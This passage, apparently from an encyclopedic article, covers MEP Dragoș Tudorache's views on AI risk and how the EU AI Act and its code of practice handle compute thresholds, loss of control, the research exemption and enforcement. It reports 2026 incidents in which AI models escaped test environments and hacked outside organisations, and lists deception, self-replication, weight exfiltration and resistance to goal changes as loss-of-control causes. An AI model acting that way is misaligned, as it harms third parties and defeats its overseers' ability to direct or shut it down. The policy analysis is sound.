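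### Compute as a measure of risk

When IoT World Today asked Tudorache about a possible law on quantum computing, he said that foundation models had emerged because computing power had advanced far enough. His answer gives a reason to expect models with more training compute to be more capable, though he was not defending the threshold.

Compute is also a practical measure, because a developer can estimate it before training starts and a regulator can check the figure without running the model. *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends compute as a starting point for finding models that may be high-risk and need closer scrutiny, and the Act uses it the same way.

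Google objected in its 2023 paper that compute tracks a model's ability only if the design, training method and data stay the same. A developer that improves any of these can get a better model with less compute. Google pointed to small models such as Mistral 7B, which performed surprisingly well for their size. It preferred performance tests, which it compared to crash tests for cars.

Google also asked readers to imagine two models with equal compute, one carefully tested and one not, and concluded that compute is a poor indicator of safety. That is true, but it is a weak objection to a threshold that only determines which developers have to assess their models. The careful developer in the example should find the duties easier to meet. Performance tests also had problems in 2023. Google itself called them "very nascent", and they can only be run on a model that already exists.

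The point about better training methods has held up well. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent gains in capability, though he still considered compute very important (Kaplan 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. In Kaplan's data, three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same results after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities after later stages (Radar Digital 2026, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*).

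The presidency's 2023 draft would therefore not have covered most of these Claude models unless they qualified by another route. Anthropic has not said how many of them are below 10²⁵, so it is unclear whether the final threshold misses any. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had recommended the lower threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026, although he expected it to affect Anthropic more than most competitors. He also wanted regulators to look at what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

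A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months. A model that would have been among the most advanced in 2023 may now be ordinary, yet its developer still has to notify the Commission and argue for an exemption. Raising the threshold would spare such developers but miss more of the efficient frontier models, so the Commission would have to rely more on its power to designate models individually. The Act lets the Commission change the threshold without a new law. Experts and governments had asked it to do so, but as of April it had not committed to doing so.

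## His view of existential risk and how far the law covers it

Tudorache has said far more about how to regulate AI companies than about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. In 2023 he joined others in warning that AI could develop faster than people's ability to steer it. But he is not known to have given a probability of extinction or said outright that he considers it a real danger.

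### Bostrom and the call for a pause

Tudorache traces his interest in AI to 2015 and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argues that a machine much more intelligent than people might be impossible to control and could wipe out humanity while pursuing a badly specified goal. Tudorache told MIT Technology Review in 2024 that the book made him realise the potential and the dangers of AI, according to Romania Insider's *Romanian member of the European Parliament spearheading EU’s regulation of AI*.

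The article does not specify which dangers he meant. In 2022 he had given CSIS a less dramatic account, saying that an article about AI in government first caught his attention. He may well have read both that article and Bostrom, but Bostrom's argument had little visible effect on Parliament's early work, since the AIDA committee that Tudorache chaired treated superintelligence as hypothetical.

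In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed it, according to Goudarzi (2023). On 17 April Tudorache called the demand for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist", but also a signal that AI needed serious political attention. He and eleven other members of Parliament published their own letter the same day.

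### The open letter of April 2023

The members titled their letter *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament*, although it was not a resolution of Parliament. The two co-rapporteurs signed it, along with eight shadow rapporteurs and two members who had led other committees' opinions on the AI Act. They came from five political groups, ranging from the Greens to the national conservatives.

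They wrote that the Act was meant for specific high-risk uses, and that powerful general-purpose systems needed "a complementary set of preliminary rules" for their development and deployment. This departed from the use-based approach Tudorache had defended in 2022.

The members said they agreed with the "core message" of the Future of Life Institute's letter, which they understood as a call for significant political attention to rapid progress in AI. This is a mild reading of the letter, in which the institute asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. The members warned that inaction could widen the gap between the development of AI and "our ability to steer it", and leave "more challenging future scenarios" possible. They did not describe these scenarios or mention extinction.

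The members also disagreed with some of the institute's "more alarmist statements", but did not say which. They noted the call for a moratorium but did not support it. The institute had wanted governments to impose a pause if the laboratories refused one. The members asked for restraint only from "other countries", including non-democratic ones, and asked companies and laboratories for more responsibility.

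In the letter, the members promised rules tailored to foundation models within the AI Act. They asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and US President Joe Biden to convene a summit on principles for developing, controlling and deploying very powerful AI, and wanted the Trade and Technology Council, a forum for EU and US officials, to prepare the summit's agenda. They also asked democratic countries to think about systems of governance and oversight, and laboratories to make their models safe, be more open with regulators and "maintain control over the evolution" of the AI they were building.

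The promise was the only part of the letter that the members could deliver themselves, and they did so within weeks, when the committees adopted Article 28b. The article went further than the letter in one respect, because it covered every foundation model, not just very powerful ones. The final Act is closer to the letter because it reserves its heaviest duties for the most capable models. A summit also took place at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted it.

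The letter's request that laboratories keep control of their AI comes closest to Bostrom's concern. Parliament partly adopted this request in Article 28b, which required corrigibility, a word the final Act's articles do not use. But the letter is weak evidence of what Tudorache believed, because twelve politicians from rival groups had to accept the wording. A vague phrase such as "challenging future scenarios" could satisfy both a member who feared extinction and one who feared mass disinformation.

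### His later statements

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and more than 350 others declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. It is not clear what Tudorache thought of this statement or of the Bletchley summit. In the negotiations that autumn, he defended binding duties for powerful models mainly by pointing to the failure of voluntary rules for social media.

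He gave similarly practical reasons after the Act passed. Romania Insider quotes him calling it a "blueprint" for setting boundaries while leaving room for innovation, and he expected companies to benefit from knowing what they were allowed to do. After he left Parliament, he returned to CSIS for a podcast. CSIS's *The European Perspective on AI Governance with Dragoș Tudorache* lists the Act's timetable, innovation, the AI Office and energy supply as the topics, which suggests existential risk was at most a minor part of the conversation.

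In May 2026, in his longest recent comments, he told teenagers that they should "certainly" not be afraid of AI. Burcă reports that he named discrimination in recruitment as one of the first risks that had led the EU towards regulation. He expected some jobs to disappear, but argued that earlier technological leaps had always created more opportunities than risks. He said AI would remain "a tool in your hands", however sophisticated it became.

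Bostrom disputes that assumption in his book. If a machine can outwit the people using it, a good record with earlier tools is little reassurance. Still, Tudorache was answering 16- and 17-year-olds who wanted to know whether to be frightened, and he spoke before that summer's incidents at AI laboratories. His job in the Commission may also have made him more cautious. The interview shows which risks he prefers to talk about in public, but he could hold this view of everyday AI and still worry about a small chance of catastrophe.

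### How other EU leaders spoke about extinction

Benifei was more direct, telling Fortune in July 2023 that the existential risks OpenAI's Sam Altman talked about "are there", and that people should neither underestimate nor "over-debate" them (Vanham, 2023). He wanted the law to focus on what was happening at the time. Margrethe Vestager told the BBC in June 2023 that a risk of extinction might exist but was quite unlikely, and that she worried more about discrimination. In September 2026 she backed a *Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, which aims for 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030 (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one*). That target is about Europe's strength in AI and does not show that she has changed her mind about extinction.

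Von der Leyen went furthest. She quoted the extinction statement in her annual address to Parliament in September 2023. At Bletchley two months later, she said she did not know how close machines were to being able to reason, but urged governments to "learn from the past, and act fast" (von der Leyen 2023, *Remarks of President von der Leyen at the Bletchley Park AI Safety*). In September 2026 she said she would bring the leading laboratories together to discuss how to "pace" AI. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson nevertheless said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards.

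Tudorache's emphasis on discrimination and everyday uses of AI is closest to Vestager's. Unlike her and Benifei, he does not seem to have said how seriously he takes the risk of extinction.

### The objection that extinction is a distraction

Some critics think politicians should stop talking about extinction. *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress*, published by the Brussels think tank CEPS in January 2024, warned that fear of a rogue superintelligence was increasingly shaping how decision-makers saw AI. Politicians have limited time and regulators have limited staff, so work on a hypothetical machine can leave less of both for helping people whom biased algorithms are already turning down for jobs or loans.

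The usual reply is that the same duties can serve both purposes. A developer that has to test its model, document the results and report serious incidents will find out about discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities. One of the Act's recitals on systemic risk supports this reply by listing harmful bias alongside weapons and loss of control.

The reply is less convincing when applied to the more detailed rules. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, names four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not among them. Developers must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, but have more freedom to conclude that these do not qualify. The final Act also does not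 require developers below the top tier to look for bias, although Article 28b would have. The critics are therefore right that present harms lost priority, but governments' and companies' opposition to broad duties explains much of that change better than fear of superintelligence does.

### Loss of control in the Act and the code

The Act does not mention human extinction. Its clearest reference to the dangers Bostrom wrote about is in Recital 110, which lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that need attention. The recital also lists models that copy themselves or train other models, and models that can control physical systems or interfere with critical infrastructure.

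A recital guides the interpretation of a law but creates no duty by itself. The duty comes from the articles, which require developers in the top tier to assess and reduce systemic risks. These include large-scale harm to public safety or society as a whole, so loss of control clearly qualifies. The recital, however, describes harm on a smaller scale, a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city", a field of activity or a community. A law that covers a disaster in one city also covers a worse one, but this law does not explicitly require developers to take special care with irreversible harm.

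The code of practice is more specific. It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals as possible causes. A company that signs the code must set limits in advance on how much of each risk it would accept, evaluate its model against them, and go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if the risks are acceptable. It must also report serious incidents. The first report is due within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights (its parameters) out of the company's systems.

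The main weakness is that each company proposes its own limits. The AI Office can object, but a company under commercial pressure has a reason to set generous ones. Signing is also voluntary, although the legal duties still apply to companies that refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed. Soares notes that this committed them to reassess risks after serious incidents and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable.

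PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* reports a broader criticism from the campaign group's chief executive, Maxime Fournes. He called the Act important but said it "was not designed to address the existential risk" of a race to build superintelligence. That is fair to the Commission's 2021 proposal but less accurate about the rules negotiators added later, which do address loss of control. He is right about the race, though. The Act does not limit how capable a model may be or require a licence to train one. It makes each company manage the risks of its own model, even if the companies are collectively moving too fast.

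### Models that never leave the laboratory

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI models had got out of their test environments and hacked outside organisations. This matters for existential risk because a model capable enough to escape human control could do so before its developer sells it.

The Act regulates products, so most of its duties depend on a company placing something on the market. MLex (2026) explains that the law exempts research, testing and development on models not yet on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But a laboratory that believes it is running a closed test has not chosen real-world conditions, even if its model then gets onto the internet.

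Recital 97, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". But the next sentence excludes from the definition of a general-purpose AI model any model used before release solely for research, development and prototyping. If a model in testing falls outside that definition, it cannot be a general-purpose model with systemic risk either, so the obligations would not apply to it despite the word "always".

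The case that the Act covers a model is stronger when a company uses it for ordinary work, such as writing the company's own software. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that laboratories usually build such models into larger systems with tools and permissions. Under recital 97, a company that puts such a system into service has also placed the model inside it on the market. The argument is plausible, but the Act counts a company's own use as putting a system into service only if it takes place in the EU. A laboratory could object that use by its staff in California does not count.

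The Commission reads the law broadly. It told Soares that the duties on systemic risk, including loss of control, apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. It also told MLex that internal use, including testing of the kind OpenAI and Anthropic had done, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. The Commission's position is easy to defend for a model that eventually goes on sale, since the developer has to assess risks before release, but harder to defend for an experimental model that the developer abandons.

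Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member who signed the 2023 letter with Tudorache, told MLex that a case-by-case approach was "not enough for legal certainty". He thought the EU would have to update the Act if the exemption proved too broad, because the risk begins as soon as the technology exists, even before the public can use it. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that the existing law could not leave a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent was operating in the real world.

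Parliament's Article 28b also required developers to comply before they put a model on the market, and did not clearly cover one that stayed in the laboratory, so the governments that opposed Parliament in 2023 did not create this problem. Tudorache had defended the same principle in 2022. It made sense when the main concern was a biased recruitment tool, which cannot harm applicants until an employer uses it, but it makes much less sense for a model that can attack other computers during a test.

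### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, evaluate it, require safeguards, and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Act does provide for restrictions, but in practice the Office backs its request with the threat of a fine. This partly supports Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, who told MLex that the Office could not restrict models and that fines were the most it could impose.

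Companies also risk a fine if they refuse to provide information, give misleading answers or block an evaluation, the lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web. The Commission had sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June. At that time, the Commission could not yet compel access. The detailed procedures followed on 10 August. They cover how developers must provide access, how the Commission selects independent experts, and how a case that may end in a fine begins and ends, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

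The Office has few people for this work. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said it had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the number of staff in the unit that evaluates models at 36. Benifei told Soares that the Office had the powers it needed but lacked political backing, resources and technical expertise. He called for clearer rules and fines high enough to deter companies, but did not want to ban research.

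A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, advises the Office and can alert it to systemic risks. The European Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss incidents of loss of control. The experts also discussed how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

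The Commission began by requesting information, and by early September it had asked more than 30 AI companies about security, independent testing and monitoring after release. It also acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed a report that the Act required on an earlier incident in May. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily supplied documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

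On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission fines either company on that basis, the company can challenge the fine in the EU's courts, which would then have to decide how far the research exemption goes.
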